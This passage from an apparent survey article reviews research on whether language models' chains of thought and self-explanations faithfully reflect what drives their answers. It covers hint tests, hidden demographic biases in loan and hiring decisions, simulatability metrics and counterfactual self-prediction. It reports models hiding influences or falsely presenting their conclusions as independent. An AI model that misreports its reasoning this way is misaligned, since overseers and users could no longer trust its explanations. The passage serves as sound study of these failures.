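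This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than the contradictory pairs. A bad argument can be an accurate record of bad reasoning, and the model may have guessed after one example. The unfaithful part seems to be the claim to have examined the constraints, since it presents a guess as the result of careful work.

### Biases that show up only across many decisions

Contradictions are harder to spot in decisions about people, which often have no correct answer, than in answers to factual questions about rivers and films. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) introduces an automatic search for factors that influence such decisions but don't appear among the stated reasons. The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loan approval and university admissions.

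A language model first reads 30 applications for a task and proposes attributes that might matter, such as gender or a formal writing style. For each attribute it rewrites the applications in two versions, one that makes the attribute prominent and one that removes or reverses it. The model under test decides on both versions. The size of the effect is

Δ = *p*₊ − *p*₋,

where *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the shares of applications accepted in each version.

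The researchers report an attribute only if its effect is statistically significant after correcting for the number of attributes tested, and if the model cites it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases in which the decision changed. They call such an attribute an unverbalized bias, using "bias" for any systematic influence, whether or not it is unfair.

Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on one loan application when a single sentence about the applicant's religion changed. It described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed.

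A difference of 3.7 points is about 93 applications. Together with the reported p-value, this implies that roughly 350 decisions changed, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. Many of the changes were therefore probably random, and the evidence that religion mattered is that the changes favoured the minority religion more often than not.

In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women, and five favoured applicants with names or affiliations associated with Black people, mostly by 3 to 5 points. The search also found influences that earlier studies of these tasks had not looked for. For example, two Gemma models approved more loans when the application was written formally.

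A comparison of two related models gives little evidence that training a model to reason makes it more likely to mention what influences its decisions. On loan approvals, the search discarded 97.0% of the proposed attributes for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and 97.2% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which lacks that training, because the models cited them too often. The two models had the same number of unverbalized biases, though not the same ones.

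Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic factors most often. It cited one attribute related to race in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But it often did so only to dismiss the attribute, as when it called someone's background "irrelevant to financial underwriting" in loan decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their detector sometimes counts such remarks as citing the factor. The search can therefore miss a model that falsely denies being influenced, even though its explanation is worse than one that leaves the factor out.

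The search worked in a test where the researchers knew which biases the model had. They instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise particular attributes, secretly in half the cases and openly in the other half. The search detected 34 of the 40 secret biases, always in the right direction, and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. The detection rate could be lower for biases that a model picks up in ordinary training, which may be subtler than a direct instruction.

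### Barez and colleagues: why reasoning is not enough

Findings like these led Barez and colleagues to argue in July 2025 that a chain of thought does not by itself explain a model's answer. They set out four requirements for a faithful one:

- **Causal relevance:** the steps matter, so that replacing one with its negation would affect the answer.
- **Causal dependence:** the conclusion rests on the stated reasoning and not on some other factor.
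- **Completeness:** the text discloses every critical cause of the answer.
- **Soundness:** the steps follow appropriate standards, such as those of logic.

A chain of thought can simplify the model's computation and still be faithful, as long as it identifies the causally important factors and correctly describes how they are related.

They then match failures to these requirements. A model that follows a hint without mentioning it violates completeness, and its answer may not depend on the reasons it gives. A second kind of failure is silent error correction. For example, a model calculates that the long side of a triangle is 16 cm, later uses the correct value of 13 cm, and never mentions the change. Following the written steps would give a different answer, so the text leaves out some of the computation that led to the model's answer.

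Soundness fits poorly with the other requirements. Barez and colleagues say it isn't strictly necessary, because a model can itself reason badly, but they also call the four requirements jointly necessary. Their main argument would hold without soundness, since hint tests already show violations of completeness.

Their November 2026 revision also examines how researchers use chain of thought. They had GPT-4o classify extracts from 1,000 papers dated April 2024 to June 2025. In 21.7% of the papers, a central claim depended on the chain of thought reflecting the model's computation. Some researchers, for example, diagnosed a model's errors by reading its reasoning. The share was 40% in medical AI (14 of 35 papers) and 38% in autonomous systems (14 of 37). These subgroups are small, and GPT-4o will have made some errors in classifying the extracts, but relying on chain of thought in this way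 is clearly not rare.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers verify a chain of thought before treating it as an explanation, and report the verification alongside their claims. They still consider chains of thought useful for communicating with users and monitoring models. Their conclusion is more moderate than the title suggests, and a small number of well-documented failures is enough to support it.

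### Does leaving out a hint make reasoning unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava replied with *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, the source of the earlier objection that an explanation that omits something may be incomplete rather than false. They apply this objection to hint tests, arguing that a chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint may still give reasons that contributed to the answer.

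They first reproduced the usual result with three small models from the Llama and Gemma families. For every model, data set and type of hint, when the model switched to the hinted answer, its chain of thought failed to acknowledge the hint at least 80% of the time. They then applied two other tests to the chains of thought that had failed this one.

One test, adapted from Lanham and colleagues, replaces the entire chain of thought with three dots. The answer changed for more than 20% of the failed chains in many settings, and for as many as 60% in one. The other test retrains the model to forget one reasoning step at a time and checks whether the answer it gives without reasoning changes. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, at least half of the chains the researchers could test contained a step that changed this answer when forgotten. This standard is lenient, because a chain passes if just one of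 its steps makes a difference.

Both tests check whether the reasoning affects the answer, not whether it mentions the hint, so a model can pass both and still fail a hint test.

#### More attempts

If a model omits the hint only because explanations are selective, a different attempt might include it. Zaman and Srivastava considered allowing longer outputs, but a model may stop early anyway, and forcing it to continue could produce unnatural text. They instead generated 128 responses to each question. Let *n* be the number of responses that switched to the hinted answer and *c* the number of those that mentioned the hint. The chance that at least one of *k* responses drawn from the *n* mentions it is

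faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

averaged over the questions, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*.

When the hint was a professor's opinion, the score for gemma-3-4b-it approached 0.9 at *k* = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was in the metadata or consisted of black squares, extra attempts barely changed the scores of any of the three models.

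A score near 0.9 sounds better than it is. If each response has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89.

A user normally reads one response, and would then miss the hint 87% of the time.

Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that the result could also mean the model is only occasionally faithful and the metric selects the lucky attempts. They reject this reading partly because the score rises steadily with *k*, but the score can never fall as *k* grows, whatever the cause. They also argue that occasional faithfulness would produce similar curves for every type of hint. But the curves depend on how often a single response mentions the hint, which can differ between types. At a rate of 0.5%, the score after 16 attempts is only about 0.08, so the curve would look almost flat. The experiment shows that gemma-3-4b-it can report a professor's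 opinion, but it doesn't explain why the model usually fails to do so.

#### How the hint reaches the answer

The most informative experiment in the reply uses causal mediation analysis, which separates two routes from the hint to the answer. The hint may act directly, or it may change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. Let *x* be the original question and *c* the reasoning the model writes for it, and let *x*ₕ and *c*ₕ be the question and reasoning with the hint. If *p* is the probability of the hinted answer, then

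direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*),

both averaged over questions. Suppose the hinted answer starts with a probability of 10%. Adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises it to 30%, a direct effect of 20 points. Removing the hint but keeping the reasoning that it prompted raises it to 50%, an indirect effect of 40 points.

The researchers used reasoning that didn't mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three data sets. The direct effect was generally larger when the hint was in the metadata, and the indirect effect was generally larger when the hint consisted of black squares. For Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, the reasoning instead made the hinted answer less likely when the hint was in the metadata.

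In many of these cases, the hint changed the reasoning, and the reasoning helped to change the answer. These results count against the view that reasoning which omits a hint is only added after the answer is settled. Such reasoning is causally faithful but not explanatorily faithful, because a reader still can't learn from the text that the hint prompted it.

Zaman and Srivastava show that, at an acknowledgement rate of 25%, the other 75% of explanations may give real but incomplete reasons rather than fabricated ones. Barez and colleagues reply in their revision that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is dangerous, even if hint tests overstate the problem.

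Much of the remaining disagreement is about which omissions are acceptable. A hint test counts only cases where the model would have answered differently without the hint. The hint is therefore a critical cause of the answer, and an explanation that omits it is incomplete as Barez and colleagues define completeness.

### Three verdicts on the same reasoning

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows that it isn't always obvious whether a model has acknowledged a hint. In early 2026 Young gave 498 questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters are public, and found 10,276 cases in which a model had switched to a hinted answer. The cases cover five of Chen and colleagues' six types of hint. Young then had three classifiers decide whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

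The simplest classifier searches for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The next uses the same patterns, then passes everything they miss to three language models, which decide by majority vote. The last uses Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

| Model | Patterns | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |
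| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |

The choice of classifier changes the models' ranking as well as their rates. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models under the classifier that combines the patterns with the panel, but seventh when Claude Sonnet 4 judges. The same change moves OLMo-3.1-32B from ninth to third. The rank correlation between the two orderings is 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.90, so how closely they agree is uncertain.

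The figures for the pattern search alone deserve some caution. The rates Young lists by type of hint average about 82%, not 74.4%, although the rates listed by model do average 74.4%. The comparison between the other two classifiers doesn't have this problem.

The classifications made with the panel and those made by Claude Sonnet 4 differ most when the hint is someone's opinion. In these cases, 97.3% count as acknowledged with the panel and 53.9% with Claude Sonnet 4. For hints in grading code, the rates are 80.6% and 77.7%. Young describes a typical disagreement, in which a model writes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry, and says that it "also" arrives at B. The pattern search counts this as an acknowledgment because the text mentions the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 does not, because the model presents its conclusion as independent.

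Young considers both readings defensible. The stricter one seems better for judging explanatory faithfulness, because the model chose a different answer when the professor's opinion was absent. Its claim to have reached B independently is probably false, even though it mentions the professor. Claude Sonnet 4 isn't a reliable standard either, since it generously counted a remark about the "expected format" as a reference to a hint in the metadata. Young had no human judgements to check any of the classifiers against.

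A similar problem affects the reply to Barez and colleagues, which used a language model to judge whether small Llama and Gemma models had mentioned a hint. The judge agreed with human judgements 80% of the time, but only 36% of the chains it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31% of the chains that mentioned it. Zaman and Srivastava's conclusions held when they repeated their first two tests on chains that contained no words from the hint.

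DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate is therefore 39%, 74.8% or 94.8%, depending on the study and the classifier. The prompts and model versions also differed between the studies, so the classifier can't account for the whole gap. But because the classifier affects the rate, a rise from one published rate to another isn't evidence that models have become more faithful unless both rates come from the same classifier.

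The measured rate of acknowledgement also depends on which part of the output researchers examine. In *Lie to Me*, a keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it. But final answers are usually much shorter, so ordinary summarising could explain some of the gap. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

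### When models stop following hints

A hint test can score a model only when the model follows the hint. As developers train models to resist a user's wrong suggestions and to avoid exploiting leaked answers, there are fewer cases to score. The open-weight models Young tested still switched their answers in about a third of the runs with the five types of hint, but a model that rarely switches can't get a meaningful score.

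Part of the difficulty is statistical. Suppose researchers give a model 1,000 questions with hints. If the model switches to the hinted answer on 300 of them and acknowledges the hint in 40% of those cases, the standard error of that rate is about 3 percentage points. If it switches on only 10 and acknowledges the hint at the same rate, the standard error is about 15 points, and researchers could hardly distinguish a model that often acknowledges hints from one that rarely does.

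Random variation can also make a model look less honest the better it resists hints. A model may switch to the hinted option by chance, as it might if asked the same question again. Suppose this happens on 5 of the 1,000 questions. If the model makes 300 switches in total, those five hardly affect the result. If it makes only 10, they are half the total, and a perfectly honest model would acknowledge the hint in only 50% of cases, because the hint played no part in the others.

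In September 2025, Anthropic acknowledged in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, released with the model, that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". It explained that its best earlier evaluations, such as Chen and colleagues' test, generally relied on subtle misbehaviour that it no longer regularly saw in recent models. The acknowledgement does not cover Anthropic's evaluations of later models.

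Anthropic nonetheless expected Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning to be "reasonably faithful", enough to be useful for safety. Staff had reviewed a substantial sample of the model's reasoning from late in training and a smaller number of transcripts from behavioural audits, and found no case where the reasoning was clearly misleading about what the model then did. The following month, Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* still described the reasoning that users can read as having "an uncertain degree of accuracy".

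This kind of review can catch a model that plans one thing and does another, but it is much less likely to catch an influence the model doesn't mention. When Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model in the series, assessed loan applications, its argument about debt and income looked reasonable in each version, and only comparing the versions revealed that religion had mattered.

Tests on realistic decisions, like those of Arcuschin and colleagues, don't require a model to follow a planted hint. But they need hundreds or thousands of applications to detect effects of a few percentage points, and they find only the influences that a person or model has chosen to test. Another proposal needs no misbehaviour, because it scores explanations by how well they help an observer predict what the model will do on other questions.

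## 2020 to 2026: judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model

A faithful explanation of one decision should help a reader predict the model's other decisions. Simulatability tests check this without a planted hint. They are older than hint tests, and early versions ran into the problem that many explanations give the answer away.

### Explanations that give away the answer

If an observer who has to predict the model's answer about Jordan is given the explanation "Jordan wanted to take credit", they will predict correctly without learning why the model chose that answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) called this leakage in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They estimated that even explanations written by people leak the answer about 97% of the time on e-SNLI and 85% on CoS-E.

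Their observer was a T5-Base network that they trained to predict another model's answers. It made three predictions for each item: one from the input, one from the explanation and one from both. If the explanation alone was enough for a correct prediction, the item went into the leaking group. For the leaking and the non-leaking group separately, the researchers calculated

gain = accuracy with input and explanation − accuracy with input alone,

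and averaged the two gains to get the leakage-adjusted simulatability score, or LAS.

For example, suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak. Accuracy rises from 70% to 100% in that group, a gain of 30 points, and falls from 70% to 60% among the other ten, a loss of 10 points. The average gain across all 100 is 26 points, but LAS is (30 − 10) / 2 = 10.

On CoS-E, the adjustment reversed the ranking of human explanations and those from one model design. The model's explanations let the observer predict 92.3% of the model's answers, while human explanations let it predict 90.1% of human answers. After the adjustment, the model's explanations had a LAS of −1.3 and the human explanations had 14.7. Crowdworkers' ratings did not follow LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer.

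LAS is fragile, though. When 97% of explanations leak, the remaining 3% determine half the score. Three of the researchers also acted as the observer for 600 items, and their item-level scores correlated only weakly with the network's (0.29).

### Predicting answers to new questions

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) had observers predict the model's answers to new, related questions, because an explanation can't give away the answer to a question that nobody has asked yet. For example, if a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too.

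In one of their examples, GPT-4 agreed that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. The explanation was factually sound but misleading about the model. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, yet it said the opposite.

For each explanation, language models wrote up to ten new questions. Annotators then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one, and the researchers dropped the questions for which it did not. The main score is

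precision = correct predictions / questions with an implied answer.

A second score, generality, is one minus the average similarity between those questions. It rewards explanations that apply to a wide range of cases.

On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 scored 81.1% when it reasoned before answering and 83.9% when it explained its answer afterwards. The researchers had expected reasoning written first to be more informative, but they found no clear difference across their two tasks.

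Precision and plausibility were almost uncorrelated (0.012). The annotators' plausibility ratings correlated with each other at 0.388, so disagreement among them doesn't account for the result. The near-zero correlation suggests that training models to write explanations people like would not make the models more predictable.

The test separated good explanations from very bad ones. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. But precision has no baseline, and on yes-or-no questions an observer might predict most answers correctly without reading the explanation.

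The annotators also disagreed about what an explanation implies. For example, only some thought that an explanation comparing the lifespans of monkeys and humans settled how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?" A prediction can also fail because the observer doesn't share the model's factual beliefs, even if the explanation is accurate.

### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, combined the baseline from 2020 with the new inputs from 2023. Their test has four steps:

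1. The model under study reads, for example, a description of a patient, says whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a similar patient from the same data set, who differs in one or two features.
3. Another model, the predictor, sees the first patient, the answer and the second patient. It predicts what the model under study will say about the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it.
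4. The model under study answers for the second patient, and the researchers check both predictions.

Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, they close 9 of the 30 percentage points between the baseline and perfect prediction, so NSG is 30%. NSG is zero if the explanations don't help and negative if they make predictions worse.

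The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven data sets covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Five predictor models made the predictions. Explanations improved the predictions for every model tested, with NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. For GPT-5.2, they raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%, an NSG of 34.7%.

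Using real cases avoids the strange sentences that word insertion produces and allows several features to change together. The choice of cases still affects the score, though. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-32B, NSG fell as the two cases became less alike. Other researchers define related inputs differently. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), for example, keeps the background text and changes only the question. Scores from different studies are therefore not comparable.

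The score also depends on the predictor. Without explanations, the predictors overestimated how often the model would change its answer. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly predicted a change in 35.4% of the cases where the answer stayed the same. With explanations, this fell to 18.2%. Some of the gain may therefore come from explanations that merely make the predictor less likely to predict a change.

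Stronger predictors made this mistake less often and gained less from explanations. Explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy as a predictor from 65.0% to 76.9%, an NSG of 34%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2%, an NSG of 23%. The comparison is rough because Gemini 3 Flash made far fewer predictions.

#### Do people gain as much as models do?

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar comparison with 28 volunteers, who predicted GPT-4's answers to variations on StrategyQA questions. With explanations, the volunteers' confidence rose substantially, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With about 700 predictions in each condition, the difference in accuracy would have a standard error of about 2.6 points if the predictions were independent, so the 2-point gain could easily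 be chance.

Language models in the same role gained much more, about 15 points for the stronger judge and 30 for the weaker. The judges could decline to predict, so part of that gain may have come from declining less often. Volunteers gained 6 points when the new question contained extra facts from the data set, but lost 2 points when GPT-3.5 wrote the question.

The volunteers' comments suggest that they did well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question, and worse when it contained a persuasive but irrelevant detail. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that the model would judge police work dangerous.

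### When explanations mislead

Explanations that improve predictions on average can still include many that mislead. Mayne, Kang and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the new case wrong after reading it. In their detailed results for ten models, the rate ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B, the smallest model. These rates may overstate the harm, because the definition includes cases that all five predictors would have gotten wrong without the explanation.

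In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide what a car should do when going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to go straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. The model spared the women both times, whereas a reader relying on its stated principle would have predicted that it would go straight again. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

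NSG averaged only 6.0% across all 18 models on the moral dilemmas, compared with 42.8% on diabetes. For Gemma 3 12B it was −30.4% on the dilemmas, so a predictor would have done better without that model's explanations.

Sensitive attributes were not generally the cause of highly misleading explanations. These explanations were 1.83 times as common when two breast cancer patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy, but in the income task, differences in sex, race or age barely affected the rate. The measure could still miss biases as small as the one that Arcuschin and colleagues found for religion in Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions, because a shift of a few percentage points changes too few answers to show up.

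Some prediction errors are unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most common answer would reach an estimated NSG of 77.8%. The measured score was 35.6%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

All the main tasks were binary classification. Predictions of free text are harder to score because a model could express the same decision in many ways. The tasks also gave the models no clear incentive to misreport their reasoning. A model that explains its answers about heart disease accurately might still misreport its reasoning on a topic where it had something to hide.

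#### Prediction without a description of the mechanism

An explanation can help an observer predict a model without describing how the model works. Suppose a model detects heart disease from an obscure statistical pattern but explains its answers with textbook medicine. If the pattern and the textbook usually lead to the same diagnosis, the explanations will have a high NSG.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues treat simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the observer has to be human. That works only if faithfulness means predictive power. If it means an accurate description of the model's process, an explanation can have either property without the other. Their own example is a printout of a model's weights, which describes the computation perfectly but which no person could use to predict an answer.

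### Do models know more about themselves than others do?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that models have no access to their own processing. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) add an argument about how models are trained. Standard pre-training rewards knowledge of the outside world, and common later training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation, so a model has no pressure to develop an accurate picture of itself.

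If that is right, a model's own explanation should be no more useful than one from another capable model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family, which had given the same answer and was explaining its own decision. They calculated NSG for both kinds of explanation and restricted the main comparison to the three strongest models in each family.

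| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The leads, calculated before rounding, are all statistically significant but small. Another model's explanation provides 88% to 95% of the benefit. If the baseline accuracy is about 72%, as it was for many models in the main experiment, a lead of 1.7 to 4.3 points in NSG amounts to roughly 0.5 to 1.2 more correct predictions per 100.

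Introspection is one possible source of the lead. Another is earlier reasoning text, which a reasoning model can use when it writes the explanation and which other models don't have access to. This text can't fully explain the lead, because the Gemma 3 models don't write such reasoning and still had one. In another comparison, GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off had a lead of 8.9 points over explanations from Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 13.2.

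In an online summary of the work, Mayne, Kang and colleagues suggest that models may have learned facts about themselves in training. For example, reinforcement learning on long tasks rewards a model for planning around its own abilities. This contradicts the claim that training provides no pressure towards self-knowledge. Such knowledge would be general, though, in the way that a person can know they tend to be cautious without observing how they made a particular decision.

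The same learned associations could also shape both the answer and the explanation. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave a company. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed how briefly the employee had worked there, while Claude's cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. Five predictors then had to anticipate one model's answer about a similar employee with more education and longer service. All five were right when given that model's own explanation and wrong when given the other model's.

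GPT-5.2 may simply have learned to associate short service with leaving. That association would influence both its answer and the reason it gives when asked. The explanation would then name the right factor even if the model had not observed its own processing.

The comparison also puts the other models at a disadvantage, because they were explaining themselves and had no information about the model whose explanations theirs replaced. A fairer comparison would use a model that had studied many of the original model's answers before writing an explanation for it. Without that comparison, the experiment doesn't support Mayne, Kang and colleagues' conclusion that self-explanations contain information that nobody could derive from a model's behaviour. Experiments that train models to report on their internal activity test introspection more directly.

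### Whether an explanation is enough on its own

An explanation can improve predictions and still leave out much of what determined the answer. *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) examines whether explanations are sufficient, meaning that they contain enough information to account for the model's output. Its metric is self-consistent sufficiency (SCSuff).

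The model first answers a question and explains its answer. Given that explanation, it then writes other inputs that could have led to the same explanation. It answers those inputs, and the researchers compare the new answers with the original. If the explanation is sufficient, the answers should not change much.

A model might explain an answer by saying that staying late looks generous. It might then invent a nurse who stays late to comfort a patient and an assistant who secretly stays late to finish a report. If it answers "to be helpful" for the nurse and "to take credit" for the assistant, the explanation doesn't contain enough information to determine the answer.

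The result depends on which inputs count as alternatives. If nobody ever stayed late secretly, the same explanation might be sufficient. Nguyen and colleagues prove more generally that if a model's output can vary among inputs that share an explanation, the explanation can be sufficient under one distribution of inputs and insufficient under another. They let the model write the alternatives so that the test reflects the model's own assumptions about which inputs are likely.

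Nguyen and colleagues found explanations generally insufficient even in what they describe as a favourable setting. This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it may seem, because an incomplete explanation can still be true. But such an explanation will mislead a reader who treats it as the whole reason.

### Asking models what would change their answers

A more demanding test has the model predict its own behaviour. Suppose a model rates a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as at high risk of heart disease. A doctor asks what would have to change for the rating to be "low risk", and the model answers that a blood pressure of 110 would be enough. The doctor can check this by entering the same case with a blood pressure of 110 in a new conversation. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) ran checks of this kind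 and found that the results varied with the model, the type of explanation and the task.

An answer can pass this check and still be useless. If the model replies that a healthy 20-year-old would be at low risk, it is probably right, but the doctor learns nothing about what tipped the original decision. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues therefore also measured whether the suggested change was larger than necessary:

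excess distance = distance to the suggested case − distance to the nearest case that changes the answer.

To find the nearest such case, they built three small data sets that contained every combination of two to four features, and ran seven models on each. When they asked only for a change, the models nearly always suggested one that worked, but it was usually far larger than necessary. To raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house with the most rooms and floors in the data set 46% of the time.

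When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, the models often suggested changes too small to alter the answer. On the income task, the average share of suggestions that changed the answer fell from 97.1% to 36.3%. Across all tasks, models found the smallest change that worked only 14.9% of the time.

Random variation explains little of this. The researchers reworded the income task 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of its failed suggestions failed under every wording. Arithmetic was not the main obstacle either, since o3 always identified the closest of four cases when asked directly.

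In 30 randomly chosen examples of its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 70B never explicitly tried to predict its own answer, and it often wrote as if an external model were making the decision. Instructing it to predict itself raised the share of suggestions that worked only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, found similar failures on more varied tasks. Llama 3.1 70B correctly calculated that a parcel weighed 16 pounds. The researchers then asked it to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, and it changed one weight from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the revised problem was 22, but the model answered 26.

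On such problems, the seven models hit their target at most 13% of the time with the simplest prompt. This partly reflects weak arithmetic, because a model has to work backwards from the target. When the earlier conversation was left visible, Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, hit its target 86% of the time, compared with 0% in a fresh conversation. A model that can see which answer it was aiming for tends to give that answer, so only the fresh conversation tests whether it predicted itself correctly.

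Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues report much better results in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026). When the larger models edited a text to change their own answer, they succeeded about nine times in ten on film reviews and on e-SNLI. But replacing "dull, predictable" with "engaging, enjoyable" would change almost any reader's verdict on a film, so a model needs little knowledge of itself to succeed. The researchers measured how close each edited text was to the original, but not whether a smaller edit would have worked. When the models first listed the words behind their answers, their edits overlapped more with the evidence people had marked, but did not reliably change the answer more often.

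### How the results fit together

These findings are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose a model rates the 60-year-old man as high-risk and gives his blood pressure as the reason. This explanation helps a predictor guess that a similar patient with much lower pressure will get a different answer, so NSG rises. It doesn't show whether the answer changes at 128 or at 112, which the model would need in order to suggest the smallest change. It also leaves out cholesterol and age, so patients who fit the explanation can receive different answers, which makes it insufficient by SCSuff.

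An NSG of 35% also leaves 65% of the gap unclosed. A model can know roughly which factors matter and still misjudge how much each one matters, and most of the evidence is consistent with this. The studies also used different models and tasks, so some of the contrast may not be due to the type of test.

### Are larger models more faithful?

Studies disagree about whether explanations improve as models grow.

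| Study | Property measured | Relation to model size |
|---|---|---|
| Lanham and colleagues | Whether the answer depends on the reasoning | Mostly falls among the largest models |
| Parcalabescu and Frank | Whether the same input words drive answer and explanation | No clear relation |
| *Verbosity Tradeoffs* | Whether explanations mention influential words | Rises within each family |
| *Walk the Talk?* | Whether explanations cite influential concepts | Oldest, weakest model scores highest, but the intervals overlap |
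| Mayne, Kang and colleagues | Whether explanations help predict related answers | Rises among small models, then levels off |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Whether explanations are sufficient | Weak relation |
| Mayne, Kearns and colleagues | Whether models find the smallest change that works | No clear relation to general ability |
| Kalyvas and colleagues | Whether a model's edit changes its answer | Rises by about 12 points per doubling |

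Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models tend to produce valid changes more often. In their results for the simplest prompt, however, the larger of two related models did better in 12 of 18 comparisons, worse in five and equally well in one.

Much of the disagreement comes from the range of model sizes. In the Qwen 3 family, NSG rises steadily from 11.0% at 0.6 billion parameters to 35.6% at 32 billion. In the Gemma 3 family, it rises from 17.5% at 1 billion to 36.5% at 4 billion, the highest score of all 18 models, and is slightly lower at larger sizes. Proprietary models show no consistent trend. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 28.4%, lower than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 33.8%.

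The estimate of 12 points per doubling also depends heavily on very small models. On film reviews, Llama's success rate, averaged over three prompting methods, rose from 4% at 1 billion parameters to 90% at 8 billion, and was 89% at 70 billion. On e-SNLI it kept rising, from 63% at 8 billion to 89% at 70 billion, so the size beyond which larger models stop doing better depends on the task.

Very small models can score badly for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. Qwen 3 0.6B gave nearly the same answer to every case, so its answers were easy to predict without an explanation. Larger models understand the task better, which alone helps them write a convincing positive review or name the medical factors that usually matter. Once models are competent at the task, size seems to make much less difference to how well their explanations predict their behavior. Whether size also matters less for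 faithfulness depends on which of these measures tracks faithfulness. To find out, researchers need to test the measures on explanations whose faithfulness they already know.

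## 2025 to 2026: testing the faithfulness metrics themselves

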